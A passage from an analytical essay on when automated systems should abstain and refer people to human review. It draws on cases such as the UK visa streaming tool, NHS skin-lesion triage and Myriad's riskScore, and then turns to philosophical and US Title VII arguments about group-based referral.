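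The model influenced who faced the repayment rules, but it did not cause all of this harm. Dutch officials and courts applied those rules very strictly, and the tax authority also found suspects in other ways. The families' trouble began when a person checked their cases, so the human check did not protect them.

The UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" from 2015 to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that challenged the tool in court, said that people from a secret list of countries got worse ratings. It said officials then examined their applications more skeptically, took longer over them and refused them more often. The charity also alleged that refusals made a nationality look riskier, which led to more refusals. The government's immigration inspector had warned in 2017 that the ratings could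 become decisions in practice. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before the court ruled, and promised a redesign without accepting the charity's claims.

An official decided every one of these visa applications, but some got more suspicion or more time than others. A rule requiring a human decision-maker in every case would therefore not have helped.

Automated identity checks are closer to true abstention. During the pandemic, many US states required people claiming unemployment benefits to prove their identity through a company called ID.me, usually by matching a selfie to an identity document. People the software could not verify had to join a video call with an employee. In 2022, a congressional investigation found that waits for these calls had averaged more than four hours in some states and that the company had understated the wait times. A failed check could also delay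 the benefits that people without wages were living on.

That investigation covered the waits but not who failed the check. Some evidence on who fails comes from a 2024 study in which the US General Services Administration tested five commercial identity checks on nearly 4,000 people. One product wrongly rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than other people, while two worked about equally well for every group. Who ends up in the queue can therefore depend on which product an agency buys.

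Credit applicants with little or no borrowing history may have no credit score. In the US, Black and Hispanic adults are more likely than white adults to lack one. Applicants without a score can still apply for a mortgage insured by the Federal Housing Administration, but the lender has to assess the application manually. They may need to document a year of rent and utility payments, and they face tighter limits on their debts than many borrowers whom software approves. Sargeant and colleagues argue that applicants sent to manual review also wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, but they base this on a hypothetical lender and did not measure either effect.

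This kind of review has a good chance of meeting the break-even condition, because rent receipts contain information that the credit file lacks. A reviewer who only rereads a thin file is unlikely to do better than a credit score.

### When can a review only help?

The effect of a review on someone depends on what would have happened without it and on what happens while they wait. A mortgage applicant without a score would otherwise be refused, so she has little to lose apart from the paperwork. Someone who fails an automated identity check would otherwise stay locked out, so the video call helps him, although waiting for it may cost him a week's rent. A Dutch parent whose claim was in order would otherwise have kept receiving the benefit, so the check could only delay it or take it away.

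The same difference exists inside a single hiring system. Suppose that, without review, the model would accept 20 of group B's 40 deferred applicants and reject the other 20, and would be wrong about five of the acceptances and five of the rejections. A recruiter who is wrong 20% of the time reviews all 40.

| Model's likely decision | Suitable applicants | Unsuitable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reject 20 | 4 of 5 gain an acceptance | 3 of 15 gain an acceptance |
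| Accept 20 | 3 of 15 lose their acceptance | 4 of 5 lose their acceptance |

A review may help the 20 people whom the model would reject and can't leave them worse off, but it can't improve the result for the 20 whom the model would accept. Among the 20 it would accept, three suitable people lose a job that the model would have given them.

The employer could review only the likely rejections and accept the other 20 applicants automatically. Reviewers would then never reject a suitable applicant who would otherwise have been accepted. The employer would make nine errors, compared with ten if it reviewed nobody and eight if it reviewed all 40, and would pay for half as many reviews. But it would hire eight unsuitable people instead of four, so one-sided review suits decisions in which a wrong rejection is worse than a wrong acceptance.

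The benefit also depends on whether places are limited. A benefits agency can approve every valid claim, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs has to turn somebody else away for each extra person it accepts. If it fills those jobs as automatic acceptances come in, there may be none left for applicants waiting for a review.

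## Is it right to withhold a system from a group it serves badly?

In medicine, group-based abstention can mean withholding a system from a whole group of patients. Doctors then treat those patients as they did before the system existed, while other patients benefit from it.

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend selective deployment in some circumstances. They consider developers whose model works well for most patients but badly or unpredictably for a poorly represented group. Under delayed deployment, nobody gets the model until it works for everyone. Under expedited deployment, everyone gets it immediately. Under selective deployment, only the groups it works well for get it.

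Their first case is breast cancer, which kills almost 45,000 people a year in the US. The few men who get the disease are 35% more likely than women to die of it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used data on almost a million women to build a model that predicts how a patient would do under different treatments. They left men out because the disease differs between the sexes and they had few male records. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right because many women benefit, men get the care they would have had anyway, and a model fitted to so few men could have recommended the wrong treatment.

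The other case is melanoma, which kills almost 8,000 people a year in the US and affects about 30 light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned one. In 2020, scientists at Google published a model that diagnosed 26 skin conditions about as well as dermatologists. Only 46 of its 16,530 training samples and 1 of its 4,146 validation samples showed the darkest of the six skin types on the standard Fitzpatrick scale. In 2021, Google released DermAssist, an app based on the model, to people of all skin tones in Europe. Google said it had gathered more data first, but there are no public figures on how well the app works in practice. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask who should get the app if, hypothetically, it helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones.

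Their argument has four steps:

1. Giving the system to the poorly represented group would harm its members.
2. Withholding it leaves them no worse off than before.
3. Withholding it from everyone would cost other patients large benefits, including lives.
4. It is wrong to harm one group for the benefit of others, and also wrong to deny others a large benefit when this does nothing for the group.

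If all four hold, selective deployment is the best option. Suppose 30,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned people with melanoma might use an app. It would get 2% of the light-skinned patients treated earlier and falsely reassure 5% of the dark-skinned patients.

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Net number helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | No change | No change | 0 |
| Expedited | 600 helped | 50 harmed | 550 |
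| Selective | 600 helped | No change | 600 |

The totals for expedited and selective deployment are close, because a small group has little effect on them. Vandersluis and Savulescu's main objection to expedited deployment is that it treats harm to dark-skinned patients as "collateral damage". *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, a paper from June 2026, similarly argues that better overall results are not enough if the people left worse off come mostly from groups that are already disadvantaged.

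Selective deployment also comes with conditions. Developers should tell patients why the system excludes them and when that should change. Health services should make it easier and cheaper for excluded patients to see a doctor, and should train doctors to assess them better. Developers should urgently collect the missing data, even at a higher cost per person, and regulators should check that they do. Vandersluis and Savulescu limit their conclusion to diseases that are rare in the excluded group. They think diabetes raises different questions because it is more common among darker-skinned people, which gives developers ample opportunity to collect data.

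### Would the system harm the group?

A system can be less accurate for a group and still improve that group's care. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this. They would offer DermAssist to everyone, with separate accuracy figures for each group, if it gave dark-skinned patients more false alarms but also got more of those patients to a specialist in time.

In *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, Muyskens, Ballantyne, Savulescu and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to a system in Singapore that screens retinal images for diabetic eye disease. The system detected 100% of the cases that needed referral among Chinese patients, 99.3% among Indian patients and 97.1% among Malay patients. Malays make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of the patients referred to specialists for this disease. Muyskens and colleagues expect the system to increase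 referrals in every group but possibly to widen the gap between groups. They conclude that using it is permissible if the benefit is large enough and every group shares in it, even unevenly.

By contrast, a genetic test from the US company Myriad Genetics would probably have harmed the women it excluded if it had scored them. Myriad launched riskScore in 2017 to estimate breast cancer risk from more than 80 common genetic variants. MedCity News' *Myriad's riskScore test for breast cancer risk adds a second layer* (2017) reported that Myriad had validated it only for women of European descent. According to Upworthy Science's *Genetic Testing Companies Are Facing a Racial Bias Problem*, women who reported any other ancestry did not get a score. The original score was twice as high for Black women as for white women, though their rates of breast cancer are similar. Many medical groups recommend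 offering MRI scans to women whose lifetime risk is above 20%. A woman with a true risk of 11% could therefore have had years of unnecessary scans if the test had estimated her risk at 22%.

Often nobody knows whether a system would harm the group. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses a system called DERM to assess photographs of suspicious skin lesions after a family doctor makes an urgent referral. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photograph. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, approved DERM for three years in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) while its maker, Skin Analytics, collects more evidence. If the patient has black or brown skin, a health professional must also review the case.

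DERM has shown no sign of being worse for these patients. NICE notes that it missed no cancers among them in the company's recent data, but that there is little data on them. The company had final outcomes for 27,747 lesions assessed with a recent version of DERM. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, and less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. If the same rates applied to these lesions, about eight would be cancers in Black and Asian people. A system that missed none of eight cancers could still have a true miss rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% would take 59 cancers without a miss.

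The same shortage of data undermines the proposal to publish separate accuracy figures, because nobody can calculate a useful figure from one validation sample. When harm is only possible, the case for withholding a system depends on how good the alternative is.

### Is the group no worse off without it?

Vandersluis and Savulescu's conclusion holds only "so long as care for those patients remains unchanged". But if the system changes how a hospital spends its money and staff time, the care of excluded patients may change too.

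Suppose a clinic gets 100 urgent referrals a week, three of them for people with dark skin, and has enough dermatologists to see all 100. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases. If the clinic uses DERM only on the 97 light-skinned patients and it discharges 29 of them, 71 people still need a dermatologist. If the clinic keeps its staff, all 71 will be seen sooner, including the three with dark skin. If managers cut capacity to 60 patients a week, the queue grows by 11 people a week, and every dark-skinned patient has to join it while about three in ten light-skinned patients avoid it.

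England has too few dermatologists. NICE cites a 2021 report that found 659 consultants and 159 full-time vacancies. DERM could relieve this shortage, but NICE says it is unclear whether DERM would free up any time overall.

Protecting a group at least costs little when the group is small. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* puts the share of patients who need this extra review at about 2% to 4%. The company charges £30 for each assessment and £17 for a review by its own dermatologist. For 1,000 referrals, reviewing 30 people would add £510 to a bill of £30,000.

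The English policy is also milder than exclusion, because patients with dark skin still get a DERM assessment and the review is an additional check. NICE cites an estimate that review would raise the share of cancers caught from 95% to about 98%. But it would also cause more false alarms. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharge decisions. If reviewers do the same for patients with dark skin, up to half of those DERM would have discharged will stay on the urgent pathway, and most of them will not have cancer.

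Even if excluded patients' care stays the same, it may not be good. The experiment by Groh and colleagues found that doctors are themselves less accurate on dark skin. In *Generalization*, Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) therefore require more than unchanged care and say that excluded patients should see an expert clinician, so that their standard of care is equivalent to everyone else's. They present selective deployment as an option worth debating but do not endorse it. Their views are not independent of the original argument, since Vandersluis co-wrote the paper, as did Mihaela van der Schaar, who helped build the breast cancer model.

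The argument is harder to apply to hiring, because the number of jobs is limited. If a model helps an employer recognize good candidates from group A and leaves group B to a slow manual process, people from group A may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people from group B.

### Is it better to hold everyone back?

Delaying the melanoma app would remove the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients but help nobody with dark skin. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods for making AI fair also level down. These methods shrink the performance gap by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served.

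The levelling-down objection is that a change which benefits nobody and harms somebody can't be an improvement in any way. Some philosophers who value equality in itself reject this. Larry Temkin accepts that blinding the sighted would make a partly blind population more equal, and so better in one respect. He does not think anyone should do it, because other values outweigh equality here. On this view, the gap that selective deployment creates is bad in one respect, even if saving lives justifies it. Vandersluis and Savulescu say that Temkin's view can give too much priority to people who are worse off, but it does not commit him to delaying the app.

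Others object to inequality because of how it comes about. They may see no value in making people worse off and still object to a gap that a company created through its own neglect. They care more about why the data are missing than about the size of the gap.

Vandersluis and Savulescu favor Derek Parfit's Priority View, which gives extra, but not unlimited, weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In the melanoma example, suppose each dark-skinned patient counts ten times as much as a light-skinned one. Expedited deployment then scores 100 (600 − 10 × 50). Selective deployment still scores 600, and delay still scores zero because it gives dark-skinned patients no benefit to weight more heavily. Extra weight supports delay only if waiting benefits the worse-off group, for example by pushing the developer to finish a version that works for them.

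Claims that delay does harm also need evidence. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that large benefits from DermAssist for light-skinned patients are "postulated, but not proven". The benefits of riskScore were uncertain too. In 2020, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centers, advised against using such scores in routine care. White women's gain from riskScore and other women's loss from missing it may therefore both have been smaller than Myriad's marketing implied.

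In its draft guidance, NICE proposed that the NHS should not use DERM until there was more research, including on black and brown skin. After a review panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for weighing early evidence, NICE allowed DERM with the extra safeguards.

A system's operator may be able to avoid the choice by setting a different cut-off for the group. In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), who work at the drug company GSK, as does Vandersluis, offer this as an alternative to selective deployment, which they say has an "obvious fairness cost". Their example is a bowel cancer test that measures blood in stool and misses more cancers in women, who tend to have less blood in their samples. The UK refers both sexes for further tests above 120 micrograms per gram, while Sweden uses 80 for men and 40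 for women. Sweden now detects more equal proportions of cancers in men and women, but more people have a colonoscopy that finds nothing.

Abdulrahman and Trengove recommend lowering the cut-off for a group when a system underdiagnoses it, follow-up tests are fairly safe and a person checks the result. The test must also help distinguish people in the group who have the disease from those who don't. A lower cut-off helps women because those with bowel cancer still tend to have more blood in their stool samples than those without. If a skin model can't tell melanoma from a harmless mole on dark skin, a lower cut-off will mostly add false alarms.

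### Does it matter why the data are missing?

Unlike men, dark-skinned patients in the US have been victims of historic injustice in medicine. Vandersluis and Savulescu compare a melanoma app for light skin with an emergency room that turns away Black patients. They see a difference because the hospital could admit those patients by changing its policy, but nobody can build an accurate model without the data. They concede that the distinction is blurred, since the data may be missing because researchers made too little effort to reach these patients. Mistrust after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, may also have discouraged people from taking part in research.

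They then consider the objection that a historically wronged group should not have to wait while others benefit. They reply that men of African descent have also suffered historic injustice and get breast cancer more often than white men, so the objection would require withholding the Cambridge model from women too, which they expect few people to accept. They think it is better to address past injustice by giving excluded patients easier access to doctors and collecting their data first.

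This reply works against a rule that nobody may benefit before a wronged group does, but it is weaker against a complaint about a particular company. Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that Google was worth $1.5 trillion and could presumably have afforded representative data, while the Cambridge researchers had a tiny budget. They then set this difference aside by assuming that money could not have solved the problem quickly. If money could have solved it, Google had a fourth option, which was to collect the data before launch. A company that rejected this option to save money can't defend exclusion by saying it had no data.

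Goetz and colleagues find exclusion easier to justify when it reflects biology, as with sex and breast cancer, than when it reflects a social category, where the missing data may be a result of past mistreatment. Skin color involves both, because pigment changes how melanoma looks in a photograph and unequal access to doctors affects who gets photographed.

Myriad's case suggests that a company can partly fix a shortage of data it didn't cause. When riskScore launched, Myriad's chief medical officer said the company was "limited by what's out there", since most large genetic studies had covered people of European descent. By 2021, researchers working with Myriad had data on more than 275,000 women, including more than 31,000 African Americans.

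### How long does temporary exclusion last?

Selective deployment lets a developer sell to most of the market, so the developer has less reason to improve the system for the groups left out. Vandersluis and Savulescu recognize that companies might build a "majority" version and make vague promises about the other groups. They also accept that some very small groups may never get an AI system.

The women whom Myriad excluded waited almost four years, until August 2021, for the company to announce a version for all ancestries. The new version uses 93 variants linked to breast cancer and weights them by the African, East Asian and European shares of a woman's ancestry, which it estimates from 56 other variants. A woman of mixed ancestry, whom the old rule excluded, now gets weights that reflect the mixture. Myriad Genetics (2021) offered free retesting to women who met the clinical criteria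 but had missed out since 2017 because of their ancestry. A retest can't change the screening decisions they had already made with their doctors.

Black women had access to the score, but it is less useful for identifying those at high risk. Myriad Genetics' *Launch of first polygenic breast cancer risk assessment score* (2021) reports that women in the top tenth of scores had about twice the risk of a typical woman, but Black women in the top tenth had only 44% more. Myriad has kept working on the score, and *A second-generation polygenic risk score (PRS) based on genetic ancestry* (Slavin, Abkevich and colleagues, 2024) reports better predictions for all ancestries.

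Another US company, Ambry Genetics, launched AmbryScore for breast and prostate cancer in 2018 and stopped offering it to anyone in 2021, partly to reduce disparities in access. Myriad's choice looks better for white women, if the score was useful, and no worse for other women, who still got Myriad's test for high-risk mutations. But Myriad could also win many more customers by extending its score, whereas a company would have much less to gain from a breast cancer model for men.

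Children have waited longer for AI devices labeled for their use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a study from March 2026, found that only 42 AI devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or 4.4%, had labels covering patients under 18. The first of these reached the market in 2015. Ten of the 18 clinical areas had none, including ophthalmology and dentistry. Official counts can overstate how many devices are meant for children, because the FDA's definition of a pediatric patient extends to age 21. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* examined 101 devices, not limited to AI, from reports to Congress on pediatric devices and found that 51 were not meant for anyone under 18.

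An age limit spares children from predictions based on adult bodies, but it doesn't require anyone to build a version for them. Doctors can also legally use many devices outside their labels, so a child may end up with an adult system that nobody has tested on children.

DERM's approval requires the company to submit its evidence after three years, and this deadline should make indefinite exclusion less likely. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* lists accuracy on black and brown skin as essential for a positive recommendation, so the company has a commercial reason to collect the data. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

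Three years may be long enough for DERM to assess 59 cancers in Black and Asian people. England has about 650,000 urgent skin referrals a year. If 6% are cancer and 0.5% of those cancers are in Black and Asian people, there would be about 585 in three years, and DERM would have to assess about a tenth of them. The number it could assess is probably smaller than 585, because 0.5% is an upper limit and DERM can't assess lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common in these groups. Patients with those lesions usually go straight to a dermatologist, and collecting more photographs of other parts of the body won't change that.

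## Does sorting people by group for human review wrong them?

Suppose the employer in the hiring example sends all 100 applicants from group B to a recruiter and lets the model decide about most of group A. This helps group B, because the recruiter is right about 80% of its members and the model is right about only 75%. Suppose also that a review takes no longer than an automatic decision. An applicant from group B could still object that the employer put her in a separate pile before anyone had looked at her application.

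US courts take complaints like this seriously in constitutional law. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that they reject some government actions because of how the government acted, whatever the result. An official who relies on someone's race or religion can act unlawfully even if the same decision would have been lawful on other grounds. Philosophers disagree about why such treatment wrongs people, and their accounts lead to different verdicts on group-based and uncertainty-based abstention.

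### If nobody is worse off

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would otherwise be. On this view, an applicant who loses nothing by going to the recruiter has no complaint. Most real applicants do lose something, such as a job that somebody else takes while they wait. The view also implies that an uncertainty threshold is worse than a group-based rule if it leaves group B with fewer jobs, even though the threshold ignores group membership.

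In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen also denies that a neutral rule is unjust merely because it falls harder on one group. The rule affects one benefit, and the overall distribution of benefits may still be just. Group averages also hide differences within each group. For example, 60 members of group B avoid review under a single threshold, while 90 members of group A are reviewed. If justice is about how individuals fare, an applicant from group A who waits three weeks has as good a complaint as an applicant from group B who waits just as long.

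On this account, it is harder to explain what is wrong with a recruiter who keeps group B's applications in a separate drawer because he finds the group distasteful, but reads them as promptly and fairly as the others. If the applicants never find out, he has not harmed them. A defender of the account could reply that the recruiter has a bad character but wrongs nobody, or that people with such attitudes rarely judge fairly. Many people will still think he wrongs the applicants.

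### Two applicants with the same file

The natural complaint that the employer did not treat the applicant as an individual applies to automatic scoring as well as to group-based referral.

Suppose Anna belongs to group A and Beth to group B, and their files are identical, including a two-year gap in employment. The model isn't given their groups, so it recommends rejecting both with 93% confidence. An uncertainty threshold would automatically reject both, while a group-based rule would automatically reject Anna and send Beth's file to the recruiter.

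When the model is 93% confident, it is right 94% of the time for group A but only 75% of the time for group B. If rejections are as reliable as acceptances, Anna's rejection has a 6% chance of being wrong and Beth's has a 25% chance. The uncertainty threshold seems fairer because it treats identical files identically, but it exposes Beth to this higher risk. The group-based rule spares her that risk, but under it the employer would send her to the recruiter whatever her file contained.

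According to Lippert-Rasmussen, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. By this definition, an employer fails to treat Beth as an individual if it looks only at her group, but also if it ignores her group, because her group affects how far anyone can trust her score.

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy. Decision-makers have to take seriously the choices through which people have shaped their lives, and recognize that they can choose differently in future. As he had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), this doesn't rule out using statistics, or even drawing inferences from race. An inference from someone's group is disrespectful when it leads a decision-maker to neglect evidence of her own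 choices. Ignoring her group can also be disrespectful if it leads the decision-maker to misread that evidence. Eidelson's example is college admissions, where racial bias distorts some of the usual indicators of merit.

Suppose Beth left work to care for her father. The model counts every employment gap against an applicant, so it penalizes her for one of the most deliberate choices in her file. A recruiter who asks about the gap would correct this, but one who skims the file or takes the referral itself as a bad sign would treat her no more as an individual than the model did.

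Group-based abstention is hardest to defend when the employer could easily check the source of the problem. If a model is unreliable for deaf applicants because it depends on speech recognition, it may still work well for a deaf applicant who took only written tests. Referring her for human review because she is deaf ignores the fact that her tests were written, and it would be better to check the quality of each transcript. But an employer with very few past cases from a group may not know which features mislead the model, and group membership may then be the best available warning that a prediction is unreliable.

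In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) doubts that this failure can explain wrongful stereotyping in general. A lost child who looks for somebody in a shop uniform does nothing wrong by treating that person as an interchangeable employee. Fairness can even require treating people as numbers, as in anonymous grading. If recruiters tend to dislike group B, Beth might reasonably prefer a score to having a recruiter read her file.

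### Insult and past injustice

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has argued that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth. A distinction can be demeaning even if nobody intends an insult, because whether it demeans depends on social context and history. On this account, leaving men out of a breast cancer model is unlikely to demean them. A separate queue for deaf applicants is riskier because employers have a history of treating deaf people as less capable. The purpose of the queue matters too. A hospital that sends patients with dark skin to a dermatologist is offering them extra care, while the UK Home Office's streaming tool put people from certain countries under more suspicion.

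An uncertainty threshold doesn't single out any group, so it is less likely to be demeaning than sorting by group. But in the hiring example, group B makes up 10% of applicants and 31% of the review queue (40 of 130). A recruiter who sees only the queue could start to think of group B as a source of difficult cases.

Eidelson distinguishes treatment that is insulting only by convention, like raising a middle finger, from treatment that would be disrespectful under any convention. If group-based referral is insulting only by convention, an employer might avoid the insult by explaining the referral and conducting the review well. Eidelson's account gives this some support, since he doesn't think treating people differently by race is disrespectful in itself.

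In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) also argues that people have a general duty to avoid compounding past injustice. Hellman starts from a 1969 case in which a US appeals court prohibited a company's seniority system because it kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The system compounded an earlier injustice by rewarding years of service in jobs that the company had previously closed to them.

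An uncertainty threshold can resemble that seniority system. If an employer refused for decades to hire from group B, it will have few past cases from the group. Its model's predictions for new applicants from group B will then be uncertain, and those applicants will have to wait for a review because of the employer's earlier refusals.

For rules that name a group, Hellman proposes in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* that courts ask why the group trait is a good proxy. If the likely reason is prior injustice, they should presume that using the trait is prohibited. She is writing about governments' use of sex in predictions, but the question also makes sense here. Being male predicts an unreliable breast cancer score largely because the disease is rare in men. Belonging to group B predicts an unreliable hiring score because of the employer's past refusals, and that history counts against a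 group-based rule in hiring.

But the employer also compounds the injustice if it scores group B with a model that past exclusion has made inaccurate. Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes compounding as a reason against an action, but one that other reasons can outweigh. She also notes that when injustice has made the data inaccurate, improving accuracy helps to avoid compounding it. The principle therefore supports collecting better data, but until the employer has that data, it gives a reason against both scoring and referral. To choose between them, the employer still has to compare the errors and delays each would cause.

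### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule learned from data fits a particular person. The more harm a decision could do, the surer the decision-maker must be that the person is not an exception. They compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider each offender's character and record.

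Cen and Raghavan would judge a decision by its potential harm, how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, and how much uncertainty remains. A correct decision can still violate the right. A judge who sentences people by flipping a coin wrongs even those who happen to get the correct sentence. More information doesn't always help. A medical model that compares each patient with similar past patients will find fewer matches if it also considers their height and weight at every age. And no amount of information about a newborn could justify locking the child up for life to prevent a future murder.

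Suppose the employer decides to reject people automatically only if the chance of error is below 10%. That chance is 6% for Anna and 25% for Beth, so only Anna can be rejected automatically. The employer can learn this only by measuring accuracy within each group, so respecting an individual right may still require attention to groups.

The right to be an exception does not, however, support a rule that protects only poorly represented groups. Cen and Raghavan stress that people can also be exceptions because the model is too simple, conditions have changed or relevant facts are missing. For example, a computer science department that selects graduate students only by their undergraduate major and grades will overlook people who learned the subject at work. Collecting records on more of these people would not help if the records left out their jobs.

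This right entitles people to caution, which may not mean a human review. When uncertainty is too high, Cen and Raghavan would have the decision-maker choose the less harmful option. For a defendant that might be release, and for Beth it would be acceptance. In hiring, however, giving Beth the benefit of the doubt may take the job from somebody whose prospects are just as uncertain. Cen and Raghavan partly allow for this. In the legal procedure they suggest, a decision-maker could defend a decision by showing that changing it would have required significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. Where jobs are limited, Beth may therefore be entitled only to have somebody look into her case before rejecting her.

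### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people have a general moral right to a human decision. He argues that machines often make fewer errors than humans on tasks both can do. He also doesn't think the value of taking part in a decision or receiving reasons can support such a right, since governments already make many decisions without giving reasons, including street stops and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals.

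Huq also rejects the idea that people are always entitled to a decision based on evidence about them in particular. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who sees a blue screen has evidence that depends on the color at that moment, while the owner, who is away, knows only the 90% figure. Huq accepts that this difference can matter when a court blames someone for a past act, because punishment deters people only if it depends on what they did. He thinks it matters much less for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court.

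Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. But he says that machine decisions are inappropriate when there is too little historical data, so his argument is weakest against abstaining on poorly represented groups. A model that is overconfident about group B does not give Beth a well-calibrated decision, so she needs an alternative until the employer can improve the model.

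Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human judgment do not by themselves justify using machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good reply to anyone who compares only error rates, but it supports human review only if the reviewer has the time and authority to weigh those considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, thinks the European version of that right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and would shift the law's focus to other ways of fostering human agency.

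Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. Taylor needed someone who could correct the machine, which is a narrower claim than a right to have a person decide every case.

### When every employer refers the same people

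Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually does not wrong anyone. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no right to an employer that pursues its own interests well. Exceptions include cases where the employer has promised to use certain criteria or where its choice tracks race. The argument applies only to decisions without set criteria, as in much hiring and lending. By contrast, a benefits agency that delays a valid claim for no good reason breaks rules it is supposed to follow.

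The moral problem arises when one system, or several systems with the same flaws, shuts a person out of a large part of the job market. Creel and Hellman note that more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used HireVue. Competition between vendors may not prevent this, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

Suppose Beth applies to 20 employers, and half the jobs are filled by the time a recruiter reads a referred file. If each employer used an unrelated model that abstained on 13% of applicants, she could expect two or three referrals and would miss about one job because of the delay. If all 20 used software that abstained on her, she would miss ten.

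But abstention can also prevent this kind of exclusion. A shared model that wrongly rejects Beth once will reject her everywhere it is used. If three recruiters review her file instead, and each has an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance that all three reject her is under 3%. The real figure would be higher because recruiters often share prejudices, but they are still likely to disagree with each other more often than 20 copies of one model would.

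Creel and Hellman's own remedy is for employers to choose at random among models that are about equally accurate. This would spread arbitrary errors across more people but do less for a group missing from all the models' training data. Their account also leaves unclear who wrongs Beth. If each employer acts permissibly on its own, the duty to fix the problem may have to fall on the vendor or the government.

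### Choice, openness and the better queue

An employer could let applicants choose between the model and the recruiter. This would weaken Beth's complaint that the employer sorted her without regard to her wishes. Her other complaints would remain, because someone who needs a job may accept a slow review, and her consent does not make the review faster.

An applicant from group B would also need to know whether the model or the recruiter is better. The employer has tested the model on too few members of group B to be sure that a recruiter who is right 80% of the time would do better. Choosing the recruiter could also reveal that the model works badly for her, unless the employer offers everyone the choice and doesn't tell the recruiter why they received each file.

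Telling people why they were referred is useful because they can then contest the reason. If the employer tells Beth that its software was trained on few careers like hers, she can explain the gap in her employment. But openness doesn't make a bad reason acceptable, and an employer that announced its distrust of group B would make the insult worse.

People also disagree about which process is better. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a system in which elites get human attention and everyone else gets automation. In content moderation, for example, a select few get human review while software handles most posts in bulk. Huq cites a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. But he reports that people found a therapy chatbot easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same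 about an automated system. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for AI decisions.

If people come to see human review as a privilege, sending everyone in group B to review is less likely to demean the group, but the people assessed only by the model may have a complaint instead. Reviewing all of group B leaves the recruiter less time for group A's uncertain cases, and 18 more members of group A get a wrong decision than under a single threshold. They could fairly say that the employer denied them a review because of their group.

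## Is it unlawful disparate treatment to send one group to human review?

Applicants from group B whom the employer sends to a recruiter could sue, and so could applicants from group A whom it leaves to the model. The main US law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applies to employers with at least 15 workers and forbids discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. No US court appears to have ruled on whether an employer may have its model abstain on only one group, so the answer has to come from the statute and from cases about pensions, battery factories and police transfers.

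The answer depends heavily on who is in group B. If it consists of Black applicants or women, Title VII clearly applies. If it consists of people who use a lot of industry jargon, a rule that names them is not disparate treatment unless jargon is a proxy for a protected trait. Deaf applicants are covered by the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires reasonable accommodations. An employer can therefore offer a deaf applicant a human review, and hearing applicants can't sue for not getting the same offer. But the Act also forbids segregating applicants by disability in ways that hurt their chances, and nobody has to accept an accommodation, so requiring deaf applicants to use a separate queue is riskier than offering them human review.

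### Is the referral "because of" the trait?

Title VII's central provision is section 703, codified at *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code. Section 703(a)(1) makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone because of a protected trait, or to discriminate for that reason in the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Section 703(a)(2) makes it unlawful to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants because of such a trait in a way that would deprive or tend to deprive anyone of job opportunities.

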